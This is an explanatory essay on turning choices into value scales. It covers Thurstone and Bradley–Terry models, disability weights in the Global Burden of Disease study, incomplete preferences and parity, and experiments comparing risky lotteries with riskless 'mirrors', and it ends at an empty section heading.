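Decision by sampling gets numbers out of comparisons by counting them. Psychologists and statisticians have long used a related method to measure how people value things. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each time a person considers an item, their impression of it is its scale value plus a random error, and that they choose the item with the better impression. If the errors follow bell curves, then

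P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / s)

where u(A) and u(B) are the scale values, s is the standard deviation of the error in the difference, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that gives similar results with easier arithmetic:

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

Rearranging this gives the distance between the two items as the logarithm of the odds:

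u(A) − u(B) = log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability of choosing A over B.

Suppose Ruth compares her three job offers on many days. She prefers Leeds to Cardiff 75% of the time and Cardiff to Hull 80% of the time.

| Pair | First job wins | Odds | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and Cardiff | 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| Cardiff and Hull | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Leeds and Hull (predicted) | 92% | 12 to 1 | 2.48 |

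With Hull at 0, Cardiff is at 1.39 and Leeds at 2.48. Adding distances multiplies the odds, so the model predicts that she will prefer Leeds to Hull 12 times out of 13, or 92% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 94%. If she prefers Leeds to Hull only 60% of the time, no single scale can fit all three results.

We can infer the distances between the jobs only because her answers are inconsistent. If she always preferred Leeds to Cardiff and Cardiff to Hull, her answers would give the order of the three jobs but not the distances, since any spacing in that order would fit. The more often she picks the worse of two jobs through random error, the closer the two jobs are.

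This works only if the typical size of the error is the same in every comparison. If Ruth knows little about Hull and her error is twice as large whenever she considers it, she will waver more, and Hull will seem closer in value to the other jobs than it is. When a comparison is very easy, the model exaggerates the difference instead. Almost everyone will take £101 over £100 every time, so the model puts them very far apart, although the extra pound is worth little. And if people's impressions of amounts have the same error on a logarithmic scale, as in the noise model of Khaw and colleagues, their comparisons will produce a logarithmic curve even if every pound is worth the same to them. Stewart and colleagues fitted their curves with a method that relies on a similar formula, and in Alempaki and colleagues' simulations it gave wrong results when the errors didn't have the pattern it assumed.

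A scale of this kind is therefore cardinal, but it may not be the one that expected utility requires. Ruth can check this with a gamble. On her scale, Cardiff is 56% of the way from Hull to Leeds. If the distances are differences in utility, she should be indifferent between Cardiff for certain and a gamble with a 56% chance of Leeds and a 44% chance of Hull. If she would much rather have Cardiff, the distances are not differences in utility.

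Measuring a distance well also takes many judgements. With 100 independent comparisons of Leeds and Cardiff, the distance of 1.10 has a standard error of 0.23, and with 20 it has a standard error of 0.52. Ruth can't make 100 independent comparisons of the same two jobs, because she will remember her earlier answers. Researchers usually ask many people once each instead, but then they can't tell noise from disagreement. If three quarters of people firmly prefer Leeds and the rest firmly prefer Cardiff, the formula gives the same distance as if everyone had the same values but imprecise impressions of them, and so each chose Leeds three quarters of the time.

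### What cycles do to the scale

Circular preferences, or cycles, don't prove that someone has no underlying scale. If Ruth's choices follow the table exactly and she compares each pair once, she will produce a cycle 9% of the time by chance. If the three jobs were equally good, the rate would rise to 25%.

Chance cycles disappear when Ruth repeats the comparisons and counts the majority for each pair, but some cycles are systematic. Suppose job A pays £40,000 with a 60-minute commute, B pays £38,000 with 50 minutes, and C pays £36,000 with 40 minutes. Ruth ignores differences of less than 15 minutes in commuting time, but otherwise chooses the shorter commute. She takes A over B and B over C for the pay, and C over A for the commute. If she made each of these choices 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model would give all three jobs the same value and predict even odds for every pair, so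 a reader who saw only those values would think she was indifferent.

Weaker inconsistencies distort the distances without producing a tie. If Ruth prefers Leeds to Cardiff 75% of the time, Cardiff to Hull 80% and Leeds to Hull only 60%, the best-fitting scale predicts about 61%, 66% and 74%. It still ranks the jobs Leeds, Cardiff, Hull, but each prediction is off by 14 or 15 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to compare the model's predictions with the original choices, because they can't tell from the scale alone how badly it fits.

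Cycles also undermine the shortcuts that make a long ranking feasible. Ruth's 1,024 states form 523,776 pairs. A standard sorting method can put them in order with at most 9,217 comparisons, which would take about 26 hours at ten seconds each, because it skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers. If her preferences contain cycles, the order she ends up with depends on which pairs she happened to compare. Adding up feature values would need far fewer judgements, and it could never produce a cycle. (Sorting also assumes that she has an answer for every pair, but people decline to rank some pairs.)

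### Which of these two people is healthier?

The largest practical use of these methods is probably the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease and injury. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, after multiplying each year in poor health by a disability weight. The weights range from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for a loss equivalent to death. If blindness has a weight of 0.2, a year of blindness for 100 people counts as 20 lost years.

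The weights published in 1996 came from a small group of health professionals, and critics objected to both the method and the choice of judges. For the 2010 edition of the study, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, asked the public instead. Respondents read short, plainly worded descriptions of two imaginary people with different health problems and said which person was healthier, a question that even people who had never been to school could answer.

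The household surveys reached 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States. Each respondent was asked to compare 15 random pairs from a list of 108 health states. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries took a web survey that covered all 220 health states. They were far from typical, since 93% had higher education and 44% lived in the United States. Together the surveys produced 379,492 comparisons, which Salomon and colleagues turned into a single scale using Thurstone's method.

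The scales from the separate surveys were similar. Each correlated at 0.9 or higher with the scale from all the data, except Bangladesh's, which correlated at 0.75. The scales from the web survey and the Tanzanian survey, whose respondents had the most and the least education, correlated at 0.89. Salomon and colleagues took these results as strong evidence against the popular view that judgements of disability vary widely between cultures.

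The health economist Erik Nord replied in 2013 that the study overstated the agreement between countries. Caution is warranted because each survey's answers were included in the combined data they were compared with, which raises the correlation. The list also ran from mild hearing loss to severe multiple sclerosis, and people can agree about the extremes while disagreeing about much in between. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that overall consistency could hide differences over particular conditions, and that their brief descriptions may have left out details that people in different countries would weigh differently.

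The surveys also can't show whether any one person has a consistent ranking. The 108 states form 5,778 pairs, so someone who compares 15 random pairs will almost never see all three pairs from any set of three states, which is the minimum needed to reveal a cycle. The single scale describes the answers of a population, and the people in it may not each have one.

### Attaching the scale to death

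Comparisons of health states show how far apart the states are, but not how far any of them is from full health or death. To place the states on a scale between full health and death, Salomon and colleagues asked some of the web respondents harder questions about 30 of the states. Respondents compared the overall health benefits of a programme that saved lives with those of one that prevented a disease. If someone judges that preventing 4,000 cases of an illness does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, that judgement gives the illness a weight of 0.25.

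The researchers used these answers to convert the whole scale into weights. They assumed a straight-line relation between the comparison scale and the logarithm of w/(1 − w), where w is the weight. Equal steps on the comparison scale then divide w/(1 − w) by the same number. If one step takes the weight from 0.5 to 0.2, the next takes it to 0.06 and the one after that to 0.015. Mild conditions therefore get weights close to zero partly because of the assumed relation. Of the 220 weights, 58 were below 0.05, which means that losing a year of life counts for more than living 20 years with any one of those conditions.

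Some weights changed enormously from those in the World Health Organization's previous update.

| Health state | Previous weight | 2012 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The household surveys didn't include the questions about saving lives. As Salomon and colleagues point out, the study therefore doesn't show whether people in different countries agree on how bad an illness is compared with death.

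*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* later repeated the comparisons in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden with 255 health states, 43 of them new. It also tried another way to fix the ends of the scale, using a conversion that doesn't assume a particular curve. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (2015) combined the European answers with the earlier ones. The 2015 edition of the global study used weights for 235 states, according to *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015*. Some countries also want their own weights. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) estimated a Dutch set from the comparisons of 3,994 people, again without assuming a particular curve.

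### Healthier or better off?

Nord's other criticism was that the meaning of the weights is unclear, because "healthier" is ambiguous. Someone who has been blind from birth and never falls ill may be healthy in one sense, although blindness affects nearly everything they do. A respondent who takes the word in that sense will give blindness a low weight, even if they would do almost anything to avoid going blind.

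Salomon and colleagues chose the question because they wanted to measure loss of health rather than loss of wellbeing. The same injury can do much more damage to someone's life in a country without disability insurance, and they didn't want the weights to depend on that. They suggest that this choice may partly explain the lower weight for blindness. The choice is reasonable for measuring health, but it means the weights aren't utilities. In the 2012 results, complete hearing loss has a weight of 0.03 and acute low back pain has a weight of 0.27. A music teacher could sincerely call the deaf person healthier and still much prefer to have the back pain.

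Asking people which condition they would rather have would come closer to measuring utility, but the answers would depend more on each person's work, family and income. Salomon and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect less agreement about wellbeing than about health. Comparisons from so many people may fit a single scale partly because the question left out much of what they value differently.

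## If someone cannot rank two outcomes, is that a limit or a gap in their values?

To build a ranking out of comparisons, a person needs an answer for every pair, and sometimes they don't have one. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) retells a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, couldn't choose between them and bought neither, though he would happily have bought one if it had been the only one there. More time might have shown him which he preferred, or his values might not have ranked the two at all.

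### Why the options aren't simply equal

Perhaps Schelling valued the two encyclopedias equally. Philosophers often answer this kind of suggestion with the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) gives a version about careers. Suppose you judge that neither a career as a corporate lawyer nor one as a philosopher is better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career. If the two careers had been equal, the legal one would now be better. But the extra $1,000 doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one, so they weren't equal.

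Utilities can't fit this pattern, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and if they are equal, raising either one breaks the tie. If the judgements in the argument are correct, no single utility function describes the person who makes them.

Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging a particular pair of careers. With enough extra pay, the legal career would be better than the philosophical one, and with a large enough pay cut it would be worse. Suppose a single dollar can never turn it from worse to better. Then at some salary in between, it must be neither better nor worse. The careers can't be equal at that salary, because 50 cents more would then make the legal career better and 50 cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. This argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop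 a heap from being a heap. Chang denies that the two arguments are of the same kind, but her critics can use the resemblance to challenge hers.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that one career is better or the two are equal, but you can't tell which. Chang replies that people are sometimes in a position to know. If you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, you may find that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what you could be missing about your own taste. Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee might fade before you reach the tea, so she offers two dresses hanging side by side instead. Her reply is convincing for tastes but weaker for careers, because Ruth doesn't know how the job in Leeds or the one in Cardiff would turn out.

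John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Joseph Raz holds that such options are incomparable, meaning that it is false that either is better and false that they are equal. Chang agrees that these claims are false but thinks the options can still be comparable, through a fourth relation she calls parity.

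Chang argues for parity by supposing that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they aren't equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. If one small change can't make comparable people incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is probably vague, in which case the argument is a version of the heap paradox. If the word is precise, some small change could mark the boundary, and Chang has only assumed that none does.

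The four explanations differ in what should happen if a person has more time to think.

| Explanation | What is true of the two careers | What more thought should change |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal | A ranking should emerge, and smaller raises should settle the choice |
| Vagueness | They are a borderline case of "better" | Thought won't uncover a ranking, but the person can choose to use "better" more precisely |
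| Incomparability | Neither is better, and they aren't equal | Nothing |
| Parity | Neither is better, and they aren't equal, but they still compare | The person may recognize the parity, but a small raise still won't settle the choice |

Ignorance is a capacity limit, while incomparability and parity are features of the person's values. Vagueness is harder to classify, because lack of time doesn't cause it, but a person could remove it by choosing a precise cutoff. If someone can rank two outcomes after more thought, that is good evidence that the gap in their ranking came from ignorance. A gap that remains is weaker evidence about its cause, because the person may lack facts they can't learn by thinking. Ruth, for example, can't work out in advance whether she would get on with her manager in Cardiff.

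### Several utility functions at once

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that people can rank any two lotteries, though they admitted it might be more realistic to allow for pairs that a person can neither rank nor call equal. Robert Aumann dropped the assumption in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out in 2004 what replaces the single utility function. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarize the rule, which uses a set 𝒰 of utility functions:

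A is at least as good as B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every utility function in 𝒰

If a person's utility functions order A and B differently, the person doesn't rank them. Truman Bewley proposed a similar theory for uncertain beliefs, with one utility function and a set of probabilities.

Suppose Ruth has never settled how much pay matters compared with seeing her family. She uses two utility functions, one giving more weight to pay and the other to family. With the first, the Leeds job is worth 80 if her partner finds work nearby (probability 0.7) and 60 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74. She calculates the other expected utilities in the same way.

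| | Pay function | Family function |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 74 | 54 |
| Leeds with £1,000 more | 75 | 54.5 |
| Cardiff | 60 | 70 |
| Hull | 62 | 58 |

She doesn't rank Leeds and Cardiff because the two functions put them in opposite orders. The raise makes the Leeds job better on both functions, but they still put the improved job and Cardiff in opposite orders, as in the small-improvement argument. If every £1,000 adds the same amount to a given function, Leeds would need a raise of £32,000 to be at least as good as Cardiff on both functions, and a cut of £14,000 to be no better on either. She has no ranking anywhere within that £46,000 range.

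Choosing Hull would be a mistake for Ruth, even though no single job beats it on both functions. Tossing a coin between Leeds and Cardiff is worth 67 on the pay function and 62 on the family function, which is better than Hull on both. She can avoid this mistake by considering only jobs that are best on at least one function.

The formula describes a gap in Ruth's ranking but doesn't explain it, because the set of functions could have different sources. The functions could be guesses about a single function that Ruth hasn't yet discovered, different ways of making "better" precise, or separate values with no exchange rate between them.

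### Differences too small to notice

A person can also fail to rank two options because they are too close in value to tell apart. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model this separately from disagreement between utility functions. Their paper is about machines that learn what people want from their choices. In their model of limited discernment, the person has one utility function but ranks A above B only if

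U(A) > U(B) + t

where t is the smallest difference they can notice. If the difference is t or less, they can't say which is better.

Suppose t is 5, and Leeds is worth 70 to Ruth and Cardiff 66. The difference is less than t, so she can't tell which is better. A raise worth 0.5 takes Leeds to 70.5, which is still too close to Cardiff. Yet she knows the raise is an improvement, because nothing else about the job has changed. A person with a complete ranking can therefore give every answer that the small-improvement argument needs.

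The two models make different predictions if both jobs improve. Suppose Leeds offers a raise, Cardiff offers extra holiday, and each improvement is worth more than 5 units. With one utility function, the improved Leeds job's lead over the original Cardiff job, plus the improved Cardiff job's lead over the original Leeds job, equals the sum of the two improvements. That sum is more than 10, so at least one lead must exceed 5, and Ruth will notice it. With two utility functions, she may still be unable to rank either pair. This would happen in the earlier table if Leeds gained 5 on the pay function and 2.5 on the family function, and Cardiff gained the reverse. But the test assumes that t is always the same, and people may well notice smaller differences between similar jobs than between very different ones.

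If Ruth has to choose between two options she can't rank, she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues show that an observer who assumes she has a single utility function will attribute the change to random error. The observer would then infer a capacity limit that might not exist.

### Letting people say that they can't choose

Most experiments make participants choose, which hides any gaps in their rankings. Costa-Gomes and colleagues offered people menus of two to five headsets, taken from a set of five with similar prices but different features. Some participants had to choose from every menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one menu for each person, who then had to make a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had first answered "I'm not choosing now" to that menu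 paid £1, or 50p in a second experiment.

Of those who could defer, 35% did so at least once, at about 12 menus on average. In their other choices, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose every time. But people who choose less often have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When the researchers subtracted the share of random choosers who would pass the same test, the gap fell from 14 percentage points to 4.

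Deferring doesn't always mean that someone can't rank the options. The researchers excluded 58 people from the first experiment for deferring even when the menu contained only one headset. Others may have deferred to get more information, since participants in that experiment could try the headsets before their final choice. Participants in the second experiment couldn't try them, yet deferred about as often. This counts against that explanation, although deferring was also cheaper in the second experiment. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

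Nielsen and Rigotti asked more directly. Their 639 participants compared gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb. For each of 50 pairs, they could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". A computer program used their rankings to choose between two other gambles for them and ignored the pairs they couldn't rank, which gave participants a reason not to guess.

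In an experiment by Nielsen and Rigotti, 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know which option they preferred, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Uncertainty about the probabilities wasn't the main cause, because 37% still said it at least once when the researchers stated them. The options people couldn't rank also differed more in their payoffs than the options they ranked as equal. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the gaps came from unsettled tastes, in this case about risk.

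However, people gave the same answer when they plainly didn't know the payoffs. In a separate test with 200 people, the researchers hid some payoffs and wrote others as complicated sums, and 76% said at least once that they didn't know. Even with simple gambles and stated odds, someone may not have worked out how much risk they want to take.

The main participants also compared the same gambles without the option of saying they didn't know. They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated in the other part of the experiment, most often in the pairs that other people couldn't rank. If every reversal reflects a hidden gap, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. That count is generous, since someone with a complete ranking would also reverse some choices because of ordinary noise. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their data can't distinguish hidden gaps from noise.

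Other researchers let people leave the choice to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants behaved as a theory of incomplete preferences predicts. But people may also randomize because they are indifferent or want to hedge. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, tried to separate these motives. Their 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger and could mix the two bets. For each bet, they also gave the known chance of winning that they considered equally good, either as a single number or as a range. Participants mixed in 63% of rounds. Of those rounds, 32% fitted indifference, 38% fitted hedging, and the other 30% did not fit any complete preferences in a very broad class.

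The last group, the rounds that no complete preferences in the class fitted, made up 28% of the rounds with rectangles and 19% of the rounds with squares. The two tasks were about equally difficult, since participants picked the larger of two rectangles 55% of the time and the larger of two squares 58% of the time. But with rectangles, people have to weigh a difference in width against a difference in height.

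This is probably the best experimental evidence for incomplete preferences, but the gaps it found clearly came from limited capacity. One shape was in fact larger, everyone wanted the money, and measuring with a ruler would have shown which bet was better every time. Economists can therefore correctly call someone's preferences incomplete even when the person's values have no gap.

Mixing may also be weaker evidence than it seems. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney tested three reasons for mixing and found that about 75% of observations fitted clear preferences plus noise.

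A better way to detect ignorance would be to see whether gaps close as people think. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that participants who could defer a choice didn't do so less often as they worked through the menus, while those who had to choose contradicted themselves less as they went on. The first result suggests that thinking doesn't close some gaps, and the second suggests that some inconsistency comes from limited capacity and decreases with practice. But one laboratory session gives people little time to think. Even after years of thought, we might not be able to tell vagueness, incomparability and parity apart, because all three can lead to the same choices.

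### When to fill in the gaps

In an online debate about whether utility functions suit humans, one commenter argued that people's preferences give only a partial order, so putting them on a single scale destroys information. The commenter wrote software that applies the most specific rule for each situation. When two rules conflict and neither is more specific, a good program reports the conflict so that a person can think about it. A single scale always gives an answer, so nobody notices the conflict.

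Another commenter replied that the loss happens only when a decision is due. Until then, a person can remember that A turns out better in some states of the world and B in others. At that point they weight the states by their probabilities, which gives a complete order.

The reply is right that Ruth doesn't have to rank every pair in advance. But probabilities settle only one kind of conflict. The figures in her table already include them, and the two functions still rank the cities differently. To compare the cities, she also needs to weight the functions. With equal weights, Cardiff scores 65 and Leeds 64. With 60% of the weight on the pay function, Leeds scores 66 and Cardiff 64. Her preferences so far don't favour either weighting.

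The first commenter is also right about lost information. If Ruth writes down only 66 and 64, she won't be able to tell later whether she slightly preferred Leeds or picked a weight because she had to decide that day. She can avoid this by keeping the original table.

### Can someone exploit the gaps?

A common argument for complete preferences is that a person without them could be led into a sure loss of money. In the forum discussion *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, someone asked how an agent could compare a world where peach ice cream is the only food with a world where Shakespeare never existed. A commenter replied that a malicious trader could exploit anyone whose preferences have gaps. The questioner suspected that the real problem was circular preferences. The commenter answered that people facing a choice will do something even if they have no preference, and that what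 they do can be exploited.

Suppose Ruth holds the Leeds offer with the extra £1,000. A trader offers to swap it for the Cardiff offer, and since she ranks neither above the other, she agrees. The trader then offers her the original Leeds offer in exchange for the Cardiff one, and she agrees again for the same reason. She now has the job she started with, but without the extra £1,000.

If Ruth's preferences were circular, a trader could repeat this forever. Here her loss is limited, because she will refuse the Leeds job once its pay is so low that Cardiff is better on both functions. But if she starts near the top of her £46,000 range, she could still lose almost all of it.

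But her preferences never required her to make either swap. She can keep what she has unless the alternative is better on every function, as Bewley proposed. She would then refuse both swaps and lose nothing, without having to remember past offers. Under the same rule, though, she would miss a raise if she held the original Leeds job and could reach the better-paid version only by first swapping to Cardiff, because she would refuse the first swap. If she knows about both swaps in advance, she can compare the final job with her current one and accept both together. She could also pick one weighting of her two functions and keep to it.

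Incomplete preferences therefore don't by themselves expose a person to sure losses. The danger comes from treating outcomes they can't rank as equally good, and accepting each swap without considering what they will end up with after the whole series.

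## Which experiments separate a limited mind from a different set of values?

Someone who turns down a fair bet may dislike risk or may find the bet hard to value, and the choice alone doesn't show which. The effects of a mental limit should shrink when the limit is eased, so an experimenter can ease it and see whether the choice changes. An experimenter can also remove whatever the person supposedly values differently, such as risk. If the odd choices continue, something else must be causing them.

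### Removing the risk

People tend to gamble on unlikely gains but not on likely ones, and to do the reverse with losses. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory describes it by giving small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. It also describes loss aversion, a tendency to count losses more heavily than gains of the same size. If these patterns express feelings about risk, they should disappear when nothing is risky, but they should remain if they come from the difficulty of valuing something with several parts.

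*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this with "deterministic mirrors", which are guaranteed payments described in the same piecemeal form as lotteries. For example, 90 of 100 boxes contain $25 each and the other 10 are empty. In the lottery, a computer opens one box at random and pays out its contents. In the mirror, it opens every box and pays a hundredth of the $2,250 total, which guarantees $22.50.

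In each row of a list, participants chose between a set of boxes and a fixed sum, which rose by a dollar per row. Someone who would swap the lottery for $18 may dislike risk. But the mirror pays $22.50 for certain, so swapping it for $18 gives up $4.50, which no attitude to risk can justify.

The test of loss aversion works similarly. Suppose 50 boxes each contain a loss of $10 and 50 contain a gain of X dollars. The mirror pays (X − 10)/2 for certain, so everyone should accept it once X is above 10. A person who still refuses when X is 14 turns down a certain $2.

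In the main experiment, 184 people valued twelve lotteries and the twelve matching mirrors. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one task usually did so in the other (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% showed the patterns with lotteries but not with mirrors, which is what everyone would do if the patterns came purely from feelings about risk.

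Hard arithmetic doesn't seem to cause these errors. When Oprea used four boxes instead of 100, and sometimes $20 instead of $25, the results hardly changed. Asking for valuations by a different method changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. He suggests that people avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly and settle for a rough value. Several theories, including the noise models of Khaw and colleagues, could explain why a rough value errs in these directions. On any of them, much of what economists have taken for a different valuation is a capacity limit, since nobody would rather have $18 than $22.50.

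### Were the participants confused?

The test works only if participants know that a mirror pays a fixed sum. Before each set of tasks, Oprea asked them four questions about 100 boxes, half containing $16 and half empty. The chance of receiving exactly $16 is 50% in the lottery but zero in the mirror, because the mirror always pays $8. Participants who answered wrongly had to try again until they answered correctly.

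Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants had made at least one error. Simonsohn described their results on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median valuation of each mirror was about what it paid, while the median valuations of the lotteries followed prospect theory.

Some participants may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, which can produce the fourfold pattern by itself. Suppose a fifth of participants pick a number at random between $0 and $25, and everyone else values the mirrors perfectly.

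| Mirror | True value | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 boxes of $25 | $2.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| 90 boxes of $25 | $22.50 | $20.50 | $22.50 |

The average valuation is too high for the first mirror and too low for the second, although four fifths of people make no mistake. If the other fifth answer randomly about both mirrors and lotteries, valuations of the two will also be correlated. *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025) includes a revised abstract of the critique that makes this point about the correlation.

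The critics also counted how many people gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it. In Oprea's data 21% did so, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% did. Simonsohn concludes that Oprea's participants were unusually confused, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the many earlier studies that found the same patterns in lotteries.

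In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among participants who made no errors, mean valuations of mirrors still departed from the true values in the direction of prospect theory in every task, and their correlation with lottery valuations was about as strong as before. He also argues that the questions were meant to train participants and did so. Error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first relevant question to the last, and only 10% of participants gave answers consistent with a lottery on all three relevant questions.

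Oprea says that random answers near the middle of the scale are exactly the kind of shortcut he wanted to detect, so the dispute is partly about words. A person who picks a middling number to get through a questionnaire is saving effort, and their error is a capacity limit in a broad sense. But they may be saving effort only because it is a questionnaire, and might take much more care over a pension. In the example above, one careless person in five is enough to produce both the averages and the correlations, so these can't establish how many people share the limit.

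Choices between two options avoid part of this problem, because random answers then push the results towards an even split, which looks like indifference instead of the fourfold pattern. Simonsohn reports that Wu ran such an experiment and found that participants were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors. According to Oprea, however, Ferdinand Vieider ran a similar experiment and found nearly identical choices for lotteries and mirrors.

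### What a match would prove

Peter Wakker, an economist who wrote a textbook on prospect theory, accepts that people can show these patterns without risk but objects to what readers have concluded from it. He points out in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025) that Kahneman and Tversky never called the patterns rational. They wrote that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also derived their theory from general features of perception, such as how people judge temperature relative to what they are used to. Finding the same patterns in riskless choices therefore supports the theory as a description of behaviour.

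Wakker argues that much of the misunderstanding comes from the word "preference". Economists normally use it for whatever people choose, while Oprea uses it for what is good for people by their own standards and explains this only in a footnote. Under Oprea's definition, the claim that lottery choices don't reveal true preferences is close to what Kahneman and Tversky already believed. Oprea concedes much of this in his reply, where he describes his evidence as support for one of two long-standing interpretations of prospect theory. Which interpretation is right still matters a great deal for the distinction between limits and values, because a government that wants to respect people's values should allow for a real dislike of losses but not for a mistake in adding up boxes.

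### Making the absence of risk obvious

The largest follow-up so far is *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), a series of experiments with more than 4,000 participants. The experiments covered two other patterns in choices between pairs of options, caution about small bets and the common ratio effect. In an example of the common ratio effect, many people prefer $23 for certain to an 80% chance of $30, but prefer a 16% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $23. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by five. This divides the difference in expected utility by five but can't change its sign, so expected utility theory requires the same choice in both.

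In the riskless versions, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a calculation. Participants chose between $23 and 0.8 × $30, and then between 0.2 × $23 and 0.2 × 0.8 × $30. The option that matched the safer lottery paid more in half the tasks and less in the other half, so someone who always took the larger payment would choose it 50% of the time.

At first the patterns matched, with participants taking the certain sum in 76% of the risky choices and its counterpart in 64% of the riskless ones. Bernheim and colleagues then tried several ways of making it clearer that the riskless tasks involved no risk. In one, participants filled in a table of what each ticket paid before they chose. In another, the screen displayed a notice in a red box that there was no risk. The researchers also ran a version with Oprea's payment rule, with and without a reminder. The common ratio effect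 in the table below is the percentage-point drop in choices of the safer option when both chances were divided by five.

| Version | Risky: safe choices | Risky: common ratio effect | Riskless: "safe" choices | Riskless: common ratio effect | Riskless: wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 | 24% |
| Table before choosing | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 | 11% |
| Red-box reminder | 77% | 14 | 56% | 8 | 20% |
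| Oprea's payment rule | 78% | 14 | 60% | 4 | 31% |
| Oprea's payment rule with reminder | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 | 27% |

The patterns stayed strong in the risky choices but nearly disappeared in the riskless ones. The tables that participants filled in help explain why. In 12% of riskless tasks, people described at least one option as if its payment depended on which ticket came out. They chose the "safe" option in 71% of those tasks, compared with 53% of the other riskless tasks.

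A reminder may also encourage people to do the sum, and so reduce the difficulty as well as the confusion, but it didn't remove the difficulty. In the last row of the table, people still chose the smaller payment 27% of the time, yet their mistakes hardly favoured the safe-looking option.

In the version with Oprea's payment rule, people who made no comprehension errors were slightly more cautious with real risks than everyone else, taking the certain sum 81% of the time against 75%. This also undermines Oprea's suggestion that comprehension errors mostly identify people who make little effort and take the same shortcuts everywhere. If that were true, people who made no errors should have been less cautious with real risks too.

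Even when people aren't confused, a match may not mean that their risky choices are mistaken. A person who understands that both payments are certain, but doesn't trust their own multiplication, may take the $23 because it needs no calculation. They are applying a real dislike of risk to the risk of their own error. Bernheim and colleagues list six possible reasons for a match, and only three imply that the risky choices are mistaken. They found little support for those three, but their experiments didn't repeat Oprea's tests of the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. Also, a mirror test that finds no match doesn't prove that people's risky choices express their values.

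Marginal Revolution's *Complexity and time* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study by Enke, Thomas Graeber and Oprea that built mirrors for waiting, replacing delayed payments with immediate ones that shrink in steps. In an invented example, a participant might be asked to value a payment today of $40 cut by 4% twelve times, or $24.51. People showed the same extreme impatience and circular choices as they do with real delays, although nobody had to wait. Participants could again mistake the mirror for a delayed payment, so this evidence needs the same checks that Bernheim and colleagues applied to risk.

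### Giving people more time

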